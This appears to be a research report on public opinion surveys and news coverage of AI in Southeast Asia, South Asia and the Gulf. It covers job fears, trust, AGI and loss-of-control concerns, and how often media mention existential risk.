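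The polls conflict partly because they asked different questions. An accountant in Pune may expect AI to make her work more pleasant for as long as she has it, and still fear that her firm will soon need fewer accountants. Differences in who took part may explain the rest, since the Ipsos sample was urban and better off, and Gallup International found more worry worldwide among less educated people (+1) than among more educated people (−14).

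The Express Tribune emphasises that only 13% of Pakistanis were worried about AI replacing their work. The figure is low mostly because few people felt the question applied to them. In the survey, 52% were not doing paid work, and nearly 26% could not or would not answer. Only 10% said they were not worried, so among the 23% who took a side, 57% were worried. If Pakistan's sample was close to the survey's average of about 1,000, some 230 people took a side, which is barely enough to distinguish 57% from an even split.

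There is almost no evidence for the rest of South Asia. Gallup International's score for the region is +22, the rounded average of India's +40 and Pakistan's +3, which suggests it polled no other country there. The AI Monitor, the Google poll and the Melbourne–KPMG study all leave out Bangladesh and Sri Lanka. Bangladesh has garment factories and a growing trade in online freelance work, so its people could have quite different hopes and fears from Indians, but none of these surveys can show whether they do.

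### The Gulf

Respondents in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia were among the most accepting of AI in the 47-country Melbourne–KPMG study. In the Emirates, 86% accepted or approved of AI and 65% were willing to trust it, according to the study's Emirati summary, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025). The Saudi figures were 84% and 62%, according to Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia leads in AI optimism, investment, and adoption*. Across all 47 countries, 72% accepted AI and 46% were willing to trust it. The Google poll found a similar mood in the Emirates several months later, with 71% leaning towards excitement.

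It is unclear whether these are the views of Emirati citizens or of UAE residents more broadly. The summary calls its respondents "Emiratis", while KPMG's *97 percent of UAE residents now use AI* (2025) calls people in the same sample "residents". Citizens are a small minority in the Emirates. Gillespie and colleagues matched their samples to official statistics on age, gender and region, but do not mention nationality. People could answer online in a country's native language or in English, so the sample could include an Indian accountant in Dubai but not a Bangladeshi labourer who reads neither Arabic nor English.

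The Google poll also describes its respondents as residents and recruited them online, so it probably misses the same people. Those it misses may have more to fear than the residents it reached, because a foreign worker who loses a job in the Gulf can lose the right to stay, and the family at home loses the money he sends.

A third survey, Ipsos' *Predictions 2026* (2025), used telephone and face-to-face interviews as well as an online panel. It covered 3,500 adults in seven Arab countries, including Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Qatar. In each of those three, between 63% and 73% thought it likely that AI would create many jobs in their country, and a share in the same range thought it likely that many jobs would be lost. Roughly two-thirds or more in each country also expected people to have trouble telling real content from fake, and AI to make personal data leaks more likely. Ipsos aimed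 for nationally representative samples but does not state how many respondents were foreigners.

None of these three surveys covers Bahrain, Kuwait or Oman. Gallup International reported a low score of −26 for West Asia, but The Express Tribune does not list the countries in that group, so the score cannot be used to represent the Gulf.

### Executives

Business leaders in Southeast Asia seem more alert to AI's dangers than their peers elsewhere. Thailand Business News' *Southeast Asia's Widening Fault Lines* (2026) reports that they ranked AI risks fourth in the World Economic Forum's 2025 Executive Opinion Survey, while executives worldwide ranked them tenth. This is notable, according to the article, because many of these executives profit from the region's boom in data centres and cloud computing.

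The article goes too far when it concludes that executives in the region are "more worried than anyone else on earth". A ranking shows how AI compares with other dangers. If these executives worry less about war or public debt than Europeans do, AI moves up their list even when they fear it no more than anyone else. The ranking also doesn't show what they fear about AI. An executive could be thinking of cyberattacks, or of unrest among workers who lose their jobs.

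Even so, the result fits a pattern in the other surveys. Educated Singaporeans were the most likely to recognise that AI could do harm, and educated people worldwide were the least likely to fear for their own jobs. Executives may regard AI as a serious problem for their country without expecting it to harm them personally.

### The same people, hopeful and worried

In the 2026 AI Monitor, at least 38% of Thai respondents said AI products made them both excited and nervous, though some may have agreed out of habit. The Google poll gives firmer evidence of mixed feelings, because each person had to choose one of four positions.

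| Position on AI | UAE | India | Singapore | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excited | 25% | 31% | 11% | 6% |
| Mostly excited, somewhat concerned | 46% | 38% | 45% | 27% |
| Mostly concerned, somewhat excited | 22% | 22% | 29% | 34% |
| Concerned | 7% | 9% | 14% | 32% |

In all four countries, most respondents have mixed feelings about AI (68% in the Emirates, 60% in India, 74% in Singapore and 61% in the United States). Among those with unmixed feelings, most in the Emirates and India are purely excited, while most in the United States are purely concerned. Most Indian respondents are therefore neither complacent about AI nor won over by it.

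People can also hold opposite expectations about a single subject. In each Gulf country surveyed, the percentages of respondents who expected AI to create many jobs and to destroy many jobs add up to more than 130%, regardless of which figure is which, so at least 32% must have expected both. This is a reasonable forecast, because economies often do both, and the new jobs may go to people other than those who lost the old ones.

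Worries about job loss, scams, fakes and data leaks recur across countries and pollsters. In Gallup International's survey, net worry about job loss was higher in low-income countries and among less educated people. Scams, fakes and data leaks come up when people think about daily life, as they did in Singapore and the Gulf. In the Emirates, 73% of the Melbourne–KPMG sample were unsure whether they could trust online content because AI might have made it.

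Dependence on AI was the most common worry among the professionals Milieu surveyed. Lighter users share it. In AsiaOne's survey, Singaporeans under 35 used generative AI least and were the most pessimistic about its effect on thinking. Behaviour at work suggests that the worry has some basis. Among Emirati employees in the Melbourne–KPMG study, 72% had relied on AI output without checking its accuracy and 64% had made mistakes because of AI. In the 2026 AI Monitor, 76% of Indonesians and 72% of Malaysians said they used AI tools even though they did not always trust them.

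All three worries are about harms that are present or only a few years away. Some people do fear AI that "takes control", but they have little chance to say so when the questions are about work and products. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* uses that phrase in describing a 2026 poll by the research firm Public First.

### Why hopes are high

Researchers and commentators have offered several reasons why people in these regions are more hopeful about AI than Americans or Europeans, but none explains all the results.

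People may be more hopeful about AI where they expect economic growth. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people in emerging economies have more to gain from AI and see it as a way to speed up progress. The Gulf results fit this explanation. In the December 2025 Ipsos report, 91% to 93% of respondents in Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Qatar expected their economy to be stronger in 2026, compared with 60% in Jordan and 58% in Lebanon. Jordanians and Lebanese were also more likely than people in the Gulf to expect trouble from fakes and leaks. But seven countries are too few to establish a link, and Moroccans shared many of those fears even though they were confident about their economy.

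The label "emerging" is also misleading. The study follows the International Monetary Fund in counting Saudi Arabia and the Emirates as emerging economies, although both are rich. Both are also among the six countries where Gillespie and colleagues found the pattern to be strongest, so poor people's hopes for a better life cannot fully explain it.

Job fears are also evidence against the idea that economic growth makes people relaxed about AI. Gallup International's net score for these fears was +7 in low-income countries and −20 in high-income ones, even though poorer countries often grow fastest. A narrower version of the idea fits better. People may expect AI to enrich their country but doubt that they will share in the gains, especially where losing a job means losing everything. Indian opinion seems to fit this pattern.

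Young populations do not fully explain attitudes to AI in South and Southeast Asia. Gillespie and colleagues find that younger people trust AI more, but the gap in trust between emerging and advanced economies remained after they allowed for age and education. Younger people were slightly more worried about their jobs in Gallup International's survey, and in AsiaOne's poll they were the most pessimistic about AI's effect on thinking.

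Trust in the state is a more plausible explanation. In Ipsos's 2025 data, 81% of Singaporeans and 76% of Indonesians trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with an average of 54% and 31% of Americans, according to Stanford HAI. People who believe that officials will deal with the dangers can enjoy the benefits with less worry. But Singapore fits this explanation less well, because it has the highest trust and the lowest excitement of the four Southeast Asian countries in the AI Monitor. Trust may keep people from panicking without making them enthusiastic. Some respondents may also hesitate to tell a stranger that they distrust the government, particularly where they could be punished for criticizing it.

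Evidence from the Emirates, the best test case, contradicts the idea that people are hopeful because AI has not yet hurt them. Half of the Melbourne–KPMG sample there had experienced or seen negative outcomes from AI, compared with 43% across all 47 countries. The most common was a loss of human contact, which 59% reported. Yet 75% were concerned about negative outcomes, slightly fewer than the 79% worldwide, perhaps because 86% had also experienced or seen benefits.

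Using AI may itself make people more excited about it. In the Google poll, 86% of Indians, 84% of people in the Emirates, 72% of Singaporeans and 54% of Americans had used an AI tool in the previous year. The shares who leaned towards excitement follow nearly the same order, at 69%, 71%, 56% and 33%. Japan is an exception, with fewer users than the United States (46%) but more people who leaned towards excitement (44%). Excitement could also lead to use, because people who like the idea of AI are the first to try it.

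Changes over time suggest that people do not stay hopeful about AI as they use it more. Gillespie and colleagues compared 17 countries, including India and Singapore, in late 2022 and two years later. The share of employees who used AI at work rose from 54% to 67%, but people's willingness to rely on it fell in most of the countries, and more people were worried. The researchers think people learned the tools' faults by using them. If they are right, hopes may be high in India and the Gulf partly because adoption is at an early stage, and the rise in nervousness among connected Indians may be an early sign that these hopes will fade.

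## What people think about AGI, superintelligence and loss of control

Pollsters have often asked people in these regions about AI at work and on their phones, but rarely about AI that might match people, surpass them or escape their control. Most of the answers come from India, Indonesia and Singapore. Some people there fear that AI will take control, but the questions are vague, and most published percentages combine these countries with others where attitudes differ.

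### The questions pollsters have asked

The public-opinion chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index* covers general sentiment, jobs, the workplace, trust, regulation and AI companions, but has no heading for AGI. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, a database of survey questions, lists only 12 on superintelligence and loss of control, which three organisations asked in ten countries. It puts agreement with these concerns at about 62%, compared with 49% for concern about extinction or catastrophe and 28% for a separate group of questions on extinction risk, asked in just two countries. The figures are not strictly comparable because the countries differ, but question wording probably explains some of the variation.

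The surveys with the best samples barely cover AGI, superintelligence or loss of control. Pew Research Center (2025) told people in India and Indonesia that AI is "designed to learn tasks that humans typically do", such as recognising speech or pictures. That description gives respondents little reason to think of a system that outperforms every scientist. The World Risk Poll's question about thinking machines was more relevant, but its latest answers are from 2021.

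Five other polls deal with advanced AI or AI as a serious danger. Ipsos asked about a "rogue AI program" in late 2022, as reported in the World Economic Forum's *Here's which countries are fearful of AI* (2023). The Elders, a group of retired world leaders, commissioned a poll on global threats and summarise it in *Existential threats*. Ipsos' *Public Attitudes on Digital Governance* (2025) asked about AGI and superintelligence by name. Forrester asked residents of India's largest cities and Singapore whether AI threatens society, and the British research firm Public First asked people in 15 countries about their main concerns.

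| Poll | Countries from these regions | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, late 2022 (World Economic Forum) | India and Indonesia, among 34 | Whether a rogue AI program was likely to cause problems around the world in 2023 | 27% on average, with India and Indonesia well above |
| The Elders, August 2024 | India and Indonesia, among 5 | Whether AI is a significant threat | 60% across all five |
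| Ipsos, early 2025 | India and Indonesia, among 16 | How far they trust AGI and superintelligence | 46% trust AGI and 40% superintelligence, across all 16 |
| Forrester (Outlook Business) | India (largest cities) and Singapore, among 3 | Whether AI poses a serious threat to society | 45% in India, 28% in Singapore |
| Public First, June 2026 (GZERO Media) | India, Indonesia, Singapore and Vietnam, among 15 | Top concerns for the next five years | Just over a third included AI, across all 15 |

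### AI that "takes control"

Public First's poll of more than 18,000 people is the most recent and most relevant. AI development ranked as a greater concern than immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalry, according to GZERO Media. Job losses, misuse by bad actors and loss of human control over advanced systems were among the most common fears. Many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control".

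The poll is good evidence that fear of losing control of AI has spread well beyond specialists. It is weaker evidence about Southeast Asia, South Asia and the Gulf, because GZERO Media describes these fears for all 15 countries together, and eleven of the 15 are elsewhere. The fears could have come largely from the United States and Canada, where people had the most negative views of what AI will do to society. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) reports that even Americans worried most about misinformation, deepfakes and job loss, rather than loss of control.

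Public First also asked respondents whether AI would make things better or worse for them, for society and for the next generation. Nigerians were the most positive about AI's effect on society, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. According to Dahlkamp, the belief that AI will benefit society is widespread and persistent in India and Singapore.

People who share this optimism may still rank AI high on a list of concerns, because they can take it very seriously without dreading it. A Vietnamese engineer, for example, may name AI as one of the big issues of the next five years because she expects it to change everything, mostly for the better. Public First says in its report, in a line quoted by GZERO Media, that "almost nobody treats them as a dishwasher".

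### Earlier polls on threats and rogue programs

Ipsos asked 24,471 adults its question about a rogue program as part of a yearly set of predictions. The average was 27%, almost the same as the year before, and the World Economic Forum reports significantly higher figures in India and Indonesia. The interviews took place before GPT-4 was released, so most respondents had little experience of modern chatbots.

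The question is broader than loss of control, because a "rogue AI program" that "causes problems" might be a trading algorithm that crashes a stock market or a piece of malicious software. It is also narrower, because the problems had to happen within a year, so a person who expected a disaster in 2040 would have answered that it was unlikely.

Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, may explain part of the Indian result. If Indian respondents also tend to call any listed event likely, their reported alarm about rogue programs should be treated as cautiously as their reported enthusiasm for AI products. Indonesia's result is harder to explain this way, because Indonesians in Ipsos's later survey were more selective about what they agreed with.

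The Elders' poll surveyed 10,659 people, including about 2,100 Indians and 2,000 Indonesians. The others were Americans, Brazilians and South Africans. Across the whole sample, 60% considered AI a significant threat, compared with 76% for climate change and 71% for pandemics. Because Indians and Indonesians together made up 39% of the sample, the combined figure for AI is almost no guide to opinion in either country.

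The answers on specific dangers show how loosely people use the word "threat". Across the five countries, 80% feared AI-driven cyberattacks, though 40% did not call AI a significant threat. These groups must overlap:

80% + 40% − 100% = 20%

At least a fifth of the sample therefore feared AI-enabled cyberattacks but did not agree that AI itself was a significant threat. They may blame the criminals rather than the technology, or may have said yes because the interviewer named a danger.

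Outlook Business reports that in the Forrester poll, 74% of Singaporeans worried about online scams that use AI, but only 28% considered AI a serious threat to society. In India's largest cities, 73% worried about scams and 45% considered AI a serious threat. The two groups were about equally worried about scams, so something else must explain why more of the Indians considered AI a serious threat.

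Forrester analyst Vasupradha Srinivasan attributes Indian concern to a partial understanding of how AI works. But Forrester also found that worry about bias in AI was stronger among more knowledgeable people, which does not fit this explanation well.

### Trust in AGI and superintelligence

The 2025 Ipsos survey is the only one of the five that named AGI and superintelligence. Ipsos asked 13,515 people, "To what extent do you trust AI and the various forms of AI?" and defined each form. It described AGI as AI that would "learn, think and perform at similar levels to humans on most tasks", and artificial superintelligence as AI that could "surpass the knowledge and capabilities of humans on generally all tasks".

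In *Ipsos Global Survey* (2025), trust fell as the described ability of the AI rose. Of the respondents, 52% trusted AI overall, 51% trusted narrow AI (systems built for specific tasks), 46% trusted AGI and 40% trusted superintelligence. Hampson, Samson and Simpson, who led the research, think the terms evoke "dystopian visions of machines beyond human control". But respondents also saw definitions of the terms, and someone without such visions in mind could sensibly trust a translation tool more than a system that outperforms everyone at everything.

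Nearly all of the fall in trust was in the share who answered "somewhat", which was 41% for AI overall and 30% for superintelligence. The share who answered "very much" was 11% for AI overall and 10% for superintelligence. About one person in ten therefore reported strong trust however capable the system was. Some of them may be enthusiasts, and others may have given the same answer to every question.

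A combined figure is also a poor guide to any one country. Hampson and colleagues found in the survey that three-quarters of people in the Middle East and Africa trusted AI, compared with less than a third in North America and Western Europe. The 16-country total of 40% for superintelligence could hide a gap just as wide. The drop from AI to superintelligence could also be steep in some countries and absent in others.

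### Whether people know the words

Because Ipsos supplied definitions, its survey cannot show how many people would recognise "AGI" without help. The Indonesian news site kumparan's *Indonesia AI Report 2025* (2025) provides indirect evidence from an online survey of 1,000 AI users aged 18 to 44, all from cities and with at least a secondary education. About 98% said they understood how AI works, but the share who knew each of four listed concepts (algorithm, machine learning, data training and neural network) ranged from 42% to 83%. kumparan calls this gap *paham semu*, or illusory understanding.

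AGI was not on the list, but if many urban, educated users do not know what a neural network is, most Indonesians probably could not explain AGI. kumparan left "machine learning", "data training" and "neural network" in English in an otherwise Indonesian questionnaire, so Indonesians may well encounter AGI too as an English abbreviation they have to look up.

A literal translation of "artificial general intelligence" could be more misleading than the English term. The Indonesian and Malay word for "general", *umum*, also means "public", as does the Arabic *ʿāmm*. The Hindi *sāmānya* and the Urdu *ām* can both mean "ordinary". Without a definition, a respondent could take the term to mean a public AI service or everyday AI, which is close to the opposite of what the pollster intends. The Vietnamese *tổng quát*, "overall", is less likely to be misread this way.

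Superintelligence is easier to translate. Vietnamese has *siêu trí tuệ*, whose prefix works like the English "super", and Arabic can use *fāʾiq*, "surpassing". These words convey great ability but not danger, and a listener may picture a gifted person or a better phone. None of the five polls tested whether people recognised the terms in any of these languages. Even a simple definition of AI confused people in Gallup's trial interviews, so a question about AGI would need at least as much testing.

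### What "taking control" can mean

A respondent who tells an interviewer that AI will "take control" could have any of four fears in mind: authoritarian control, concentration of power, people ceding more and more decisions to AI, or superintelligence. The website Clearer Thinking gives each of these a separate entry in its list of worries about AI.

The most literal reading is that people fear loss of control in the researchers' sense, a machine that resists correction. Public First's results give this reading some support, since GZERO Media lists loss of human control over advanced systems separately from job losses and misuse by bad actors. The people who sorted the answers apparently saw a distinct fear. But that was their interpretation, and they would have to guess much of what a respondent meant by a short answer such as "the machines will control us".

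A second meaning of loss of control is dependence on AI, and there is more evidence for it in Southeast Asia. In kumparan's survey, 68% of the Indonesian users, and 71% of those aged 18 to 28, said they depended on AI in their daily activities. Over-dependence was also the top worry in Milieu's survey of professionals. Dependence can be emotional as well as practical. Two-thirds of people use AI for emotional support at least once a month, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* (2025), which draws on repeated surveys of more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. Many users who depend on AI may be content to do so, so these percentages measure exposure to the problem rather than fear of it.

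The Collective Intelligence Project also asked about AI agents that book, buy and write on a person's behalf. *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that participants liked the convenience but did not want to give up control over what the software does in their name. This concern is modest compared with extinction, but it is related to the slow loss of control that the *Singapore Consensus* describes.

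Third, people may fear what a government or company will do with AI. *Cultural and Regional Influences on Global AI Apprehension* (Frimpong, 2024) finds that concern in Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt centres on state surveillance and its threat to free expression. The paper reviews published work in English, so it may reflect scholars' worries more than residents'. Frimpong also writes that Middle Eastern concerns are often about political stability and social order, which is closer to a government's view than a dissident's.

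Hampson and colleagues found that nearly everyone they surveyed in India was worried about how their data is handled, but people may have been thinking of thieves and advertisers rather than the state. When Singaporeans named AI's harms in their own words, they rarely mentioned authoritarian governments, though some may have been reluctant to criticise the authorities.

A fourth concern is foreign ownership of AI. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports that people in the Public First poll trusted models from their own country most, and more than three-quarters thought it important to keep their data inside the country. Respondents in India and Vietnam mostly saw the United States as the leader in AI, while those in Indonesia and Singapore mostly saw China. For someone in Jakarta, "AI takes control" could therefore mean that a Chinese or American company comes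 to run essential services in Indonesia. Most of those who distrusted American models were still using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

These fears call for different remedies. A national AI model would reassure people who worry about foreign owners, but it could alarm those who worry about surveillance. Any agreement on dangerous systems would also have to cover one more developer. Campaigners who count all four groups as supporters of limits on superintelligence will probably overestimate their support.

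### Films, religion and social media

None of the five polls asked about films or religious teaching, two obvious possible sources of people's ideas about thinking machines. Frimpong's review links Japanese ease with AI to a culture that has integrated robots into everyday life, but it covers no country in South or Southeast Asia. These studies provide no evidence that Hollywood films make Indians afraid of AI, or that Islam makes Indonesians or Saudis wary of artificial minds.

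There is better evidence that people learn about AI through informal channels. The Indonesian users in kumparan's survey relied on them, above all on social media and YouTube. A film about a robot uprising may reach them there as a short clip, next to a tutorial on writing better prompts and a warning about voice-cloning scams.

### An American comparison

The Future of Life Institute asked Americans a much more direct question in a national poll, and 64% agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The institute campaigns for that policy.

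This 64% is not directly comparable with the 40% who trust superintelligence in the Ipsos survey, so the two figures don't show that Americans are more cautious. The American question was about what developers should be allowed to do, while Ipsos asked about trust. The definitions also differed slightly, with the institute describing superintelligence as outperforming all humans at "most cognitive tasks" and Ipsos at "generally all tasks". The safety condition in the American question matters most, because few people will say that a company should build something before it is safe. Someone who trusts AI and expects scientists to make it safe can agree as readily as someone who wants a permanent ban.

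Public First's question about society is a fairer comparison because it used the same wording everywhere. In 2024, 39% of Americans expected AI to make society better and 34% expected it to make society worse, according to Dahlkamp. By 2026 the figures were 31% and 40%, while Indians and Singaporeans have stayed hopeful. Indians might still support a condition like the institute's as strongly as Americans do, since people who are hopeful about a technology have good reason to want it tested.

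### No opinion and no concern

In the Public First poll, nearly two-thirds of respondents did not rank AI among their top concerns. Some presumably think AI is safe, some may worry about it but less than about food prices, and others may never have thought about it. The published figure combines all three groups.

Campaigners sometimes count people without an opinion as allies. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure seems to include everyone except the 5% who supported the status quo of unregulated development, so it would include people who were unsure. In the Elders' poll, 29% said they knew little or nothing about the risks of AI, and it would be just as wrong to count them as unafraid.

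The problem is greatest where few people have heard of AI. In India, only 46% of adults in Pew's sample said they had. Suppose that they held the same views as Forrester's big-city sample, in which 45% saw a serious threat to society, and that everyone else had no view:

- 45% of 46% is about 21% of adults who see a serious threat.
- 55% of 46% is about 25% who have heard of AI and do not see one.
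- The remaining 54% have no opinion.

The true numbers will differ, because villagers who have heard of AI may not think like residents of Mumbai. But the example shows how a headline figure of 45% could come from a country where about one adult in five is alarmed and more than half have no view. The quarter who have thought about the issue and are not worried may resist rules that would slow down useful products, while the majority could still be persuaded either way.

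Pollsters can tell these groups apart by first asking whether a person has heard of AI, as Gallup now does. They can then ask how likely a given danger is and how bad it would be, with "don't know" as an option each time.

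## How newspapers and news sites in these regions present AI

News outlets in Southeast Asia, South Asia and the Gulf present AI mostly as a useful tool and a source of growth. When they cover its dangers, they write mainly about scams, fakes and lost jobs. Loss of control and extinction seem to come up in only a few of every hundred articles on AI, and no study has counted mentions of AGI. Most of this evidence comes from English-language outlets and from before 2025.

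### How a content analysis works

In a content analysis, researchers choose outlets and dates, collect the articles that match certain search words, and sort them by tone and frame. A frame is the angle from which a story presents an issue. The communication scholar Robert Entman divided it into four parts: the problem, its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. If a bank replaces 500 clerks with software, one newspaper may present the problem as unemployment, blame the bank's greed and call for compensation, while another may present it as a shortage of skills, blame the schools and call for training.

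For *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) searched a news archive for "AI" and "artificial intelligence" and got 48,201 articles, including some about Air India. They then used a language model to select the 8,924 articles in which artificial intelligence was a central topic.

Researchers can then code the articles with a fixed list of frames. A common list, by Matthew Nisbet, has eight frames for science news, including economic competitiveness, ethics and "Pandora's box", the idea that a technology may have uncontrollable results. A fixed list makes studies comparable, but coders may miss frames that are not on it. Other researchers derive the frames from the articles themselves. Critics say such work is hard to replicate or compare, according to *A Model for Analyzing Media Discourse* (2026).

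Large studies use software because they cover tens of thousands of articles, too many to read by hand. A topic model finds words that tend to appear together, such as "startup", "investor" and "revenue", and the researcher names the group "business". Topic models identify subjects better than opinions, because an article praising an investment shares much of its vocabulary with one attacking it. In newer studies, researchers have a language model read each article and answer questions about it.

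To check the coding, two people sort the same sample separately and compare results. Krippendorff's alpha measures how far they agree after allowing for chance, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) reports an alpha of 0.97 for two people who sorted 1,060 descriptions of harm. The language model that then sorted the rest was much less reliable, matching the human coders on 64% of the sample, so the researchers reported only the six categories it recognised best.

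*Global news media coverage of artificial intelligence* (Ittefaq, Zain and colleagues, 2025) is one of the widest comparisons, covering newspapers in 12 countries from 2010 to 2023. Business was the most common of the nine frames it found, and there were differences between richer and poorer countries. Most of those years came before ChatGPT, when AI was news mainly to investors and companies. Piper and Pearman also criticise this kind of study for relying on topic models or word lists, which can miss a story's point.

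### Southeast Asia

*Exploring AI identity* (Tandoc, Seet and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful study in the region. It is based on 336 hand-coded articles from three major Singaporean news sites about communicative AI (systems that converse with people, such as chatbots). The articles mostly stressed benefits and advances, and presented the systems as tools rather than social actors. A reader who thinks of a chatbot as a tool has little reason to wonder whether it could resist correction. After ChatGPT appeared, the coverage dealt more with risks, regulation, responsibility and conflict.

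*News Coverage of Artificial Intelligence in Online News* (Al-Zoubi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a much smaller study, compares the Singaporean broadcaster CNA with Al Jazeera English and the American network CNN. It covers 44 stories from March 2022 to March 2024, all about AI in journalism. Economic competitiveness was the most common frame at CNA (5 of 15 stories) and Al Jazeera (4 of 10), while ethics was the most common at CNN (8 of 19). CNN's tone was mostly negative, and the other two were mostly neutral. These numbers are too small to support much. If the coders had moved one Al Jazeera story from economics to ethics, ethics would have been the most common frame there too. Journalists may also write differently about a technology that threatens their own jobs.

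In *Could Artificial Intelligence Replace Human Jobs*, Mahaputra and Febriana (2024) searched five of Indonesia's most trusted online news brands for stories about AI replacing workers. They found 18 on Detik, 8 on CNN Indonesia, 5 on Kompas, 2 on Liputan 6 and none on the state broadcaster TVRI. The issue was prominent in January 2024, after technology companies had laid off about 25,000 people. Using Entman's four-part framing model, the researchers found that Detik and CNN Indonesia both warned that AI could take jobs and described how it helps people. They think this mixture could build public trust in AI, but they did not ask readers about it.

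There is hardly any research on the rest of the region. Allaham and colleagues' 27-country collection includes 1,230 articles from the Philippines and 166 from Malaysia, but the results combine them with articles from India, Japan, China and elsewhere. There is therefore no separate figure for the Philippines, even though fears about jobs are strong there. The collection contains no articles from Vietnam, Thailand or Indonesia.

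### India and Pakistan

Indian newspapers are more positive about AI than North American ones. Piper and Pearman's collection of articles from January 2022 to September 2024 includes 3,167 on AI from the *Times of India*, the *Hindustan Times* and *The Hindu*. Two language models judged each article's tone and stated the moral of its story. About 33% of North American articles on AI were negative, compared with 13% to 15% in India, China and the Middle East.

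The morals of North American stories also more often taught scepticism or warned of greed and exploitation, while those from the other regions more often praised progress, prosperity and cooperation. The odds that an article carried a cautionary moral were 48% lower in the Indian papers than in the North American ones. Much of that gap reflects tone, since the odds were only 21% lower among articles of the same tone.

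When Indian outlets report harm from AI, they concentrate on people who misuse it. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed 1,255 articles about AI's harms from four Indian outlets, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Nearly half came from the *Times of India*.

| Type of harm | India | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse, such as scams, cyberattacks and disinformation | 35% | 31% |
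| Harm to jobs, equality, culture or the environment | 29% | 37% |
| False information that AI produces or spreads by accident | 16% | 20% |
| Privacy and security | 16% | 14% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 16% | 20% |
| Unsafe or faulty AI systems | 15% | 20% |
| Over-reliance and loss of human agency | 8% | 9% |

Indian articles covered economic harm less than American ones did, even though Indians were among the most worried in the world about losing their jobs to AI. English-language news is therefore unlikely to be the main source of that fear, which may come from work, relatives or news in other languages.

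The evidence on Pakistan is limited to opinion columns. Abbas and Ashfaq (2025), in *Representations of Artificial Intelligence in Pakistani Newspapers*, found only 37 columns on AI in *Dawn*, *The Nation* and *Pakistan Today* between January 2023 and January 2024, or about one per newspaper per month. Of these, 12 were positive, 9 negative and 16 neutral. In the largest group, 11 columns, columnists weighed AI's risks against its rewards, and 6 of those columns were negative. Another 6 columns were about education, 5 were about law and order, and only one was about business. Four of the law and order columns were positive, with columnists hoping that AI would speed up the courts.

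Pakistani columnists seem to discuss AI as a matter for schools, courts and the army more than for companies. These results can't be compared directly with the Indian ones, because columnists argue a position while business reporters cover product launches. The researchers' list of negative themes included job losses, cyberattacks and autonomous warfare, but not extinction or loss of control, so a column about either would have counted as negative without appearing as a separate theme.

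### The Gulf

Piper and Pearman's "Middle East" sample covers only the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. It consists of 1,239 articles on AI from *The National* in Abu Dhabi, *Gulf News* in Dubai and Al Jazeera English in Doha. These articles were about as positive as the Indian ones. In both groups, the odds that an article was positive rather than negative were more than five times the odds for North American articles.

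Gulf outlets drew more cautious lessons about AI than their tone suggests. Among articles of the same tone, they were about as likely as North American outlets to draw a cautionary lesson. This may be partly because the researchers' list of cautionary words includes "responsibility", "trust" and "security", so an article about a minister who promises trustworthy AI could count as cautious even if it describes no danger.

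These three outlets publish in English for foreign residents and readers abroad, so they are weak evidence of what Emirati or Qatari citizens read in Arabic. The 27-country study does not cover the Emirati or Qatari press, because its Middle Eastern articles come from Israel and Turkey.

### Coverage in 2026

The most recent figures come from CARMA, a media monitoring company. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) analysed 6,006 articles that 500 leading outlets in 45 markets published between January and June 2026. Opportunities made up 67% of the mentions of opportunity or risk, down from 72% in 2025. The share of coverage with a negative tone rose from 13% to 28%, and the positive share fell from 57% to 47%.

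Outlets in Asia and the Emirates were the most likely to present AI as an opportunity to transform the economy or society rather than improve things gradually. European coverage was more measured. The previous edition found a similar pattern, with media in the Middle East and North Africa treating AI as an opportunity for development, according to Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious*.

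Sanchis also rates how severe AI's risks appear in each market's coverage. European outlets presented the risks as most severe, while outlets in the Middle East and Africa mostly presented them as low or medium. Asian coverage was "pragmatic and relatively cautious". The charts show Singapore, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE separately, but they give no percentages and leave out South Asia.

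CARMA's figures are best treated as rough. They rest on an average of 133 articles per market, and the number of markets grew from 37 to 45 between editions, so some of the apparent change in tone may come from the added markets. CARMA writes for public-relations staff and benefits if they believe that AI's reputation needs constant watching. The editing is also careless. A sentence that singles out Saudi Arabia and the Emirates for their emphasis on competitiveness includes the phrase "depending on your full dataset", which looks like a note left in by mistake.

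### How often loss of control and extinction appear

Allaham and colleagues' 27-country study comes closest to a direct count of how often news articles mention existential risks from AI. Among 16,312 articles that reported some harm from AI, 7.2% mentioned existential risks such as human extinction, loss of control and AI acting against human interests. Economic harm appeared in 25.3% and deception or manipulation in 18.5%.

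The true share for existential risks is probably lower than 7.2%. In the test sample, the language model found 36 of the 38 existential harms but wrongly added about 12 others, so only 75% of what it labelled existential really was. A rough correction multiplies the result by the share of labels that were right and divides it by the share of cases the model found:

7.2% × 0.75 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 5.7%

These are percentages of articles that report harm. Many of the 42,853 articles the researchers began with reported none. Existential risks appeared in about 2.8% of all the articles before the correction and 2.2% after it.

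Talk of extinction was less common in the Asian press than in Europe and the Middle East, the two highest regions at 9% each, though the study shows Asia's share only in a chart. About 77% of the articles collected from Asia came from India, Pakistan, the Philippines, Singapore and Malaysia, so the Asian results mostly describe the English-language press of South and Southeast Asia. North America's share was 6.7%, so talk of extinction is uncommon there too, and its rarity in Asia needs no special explanation.

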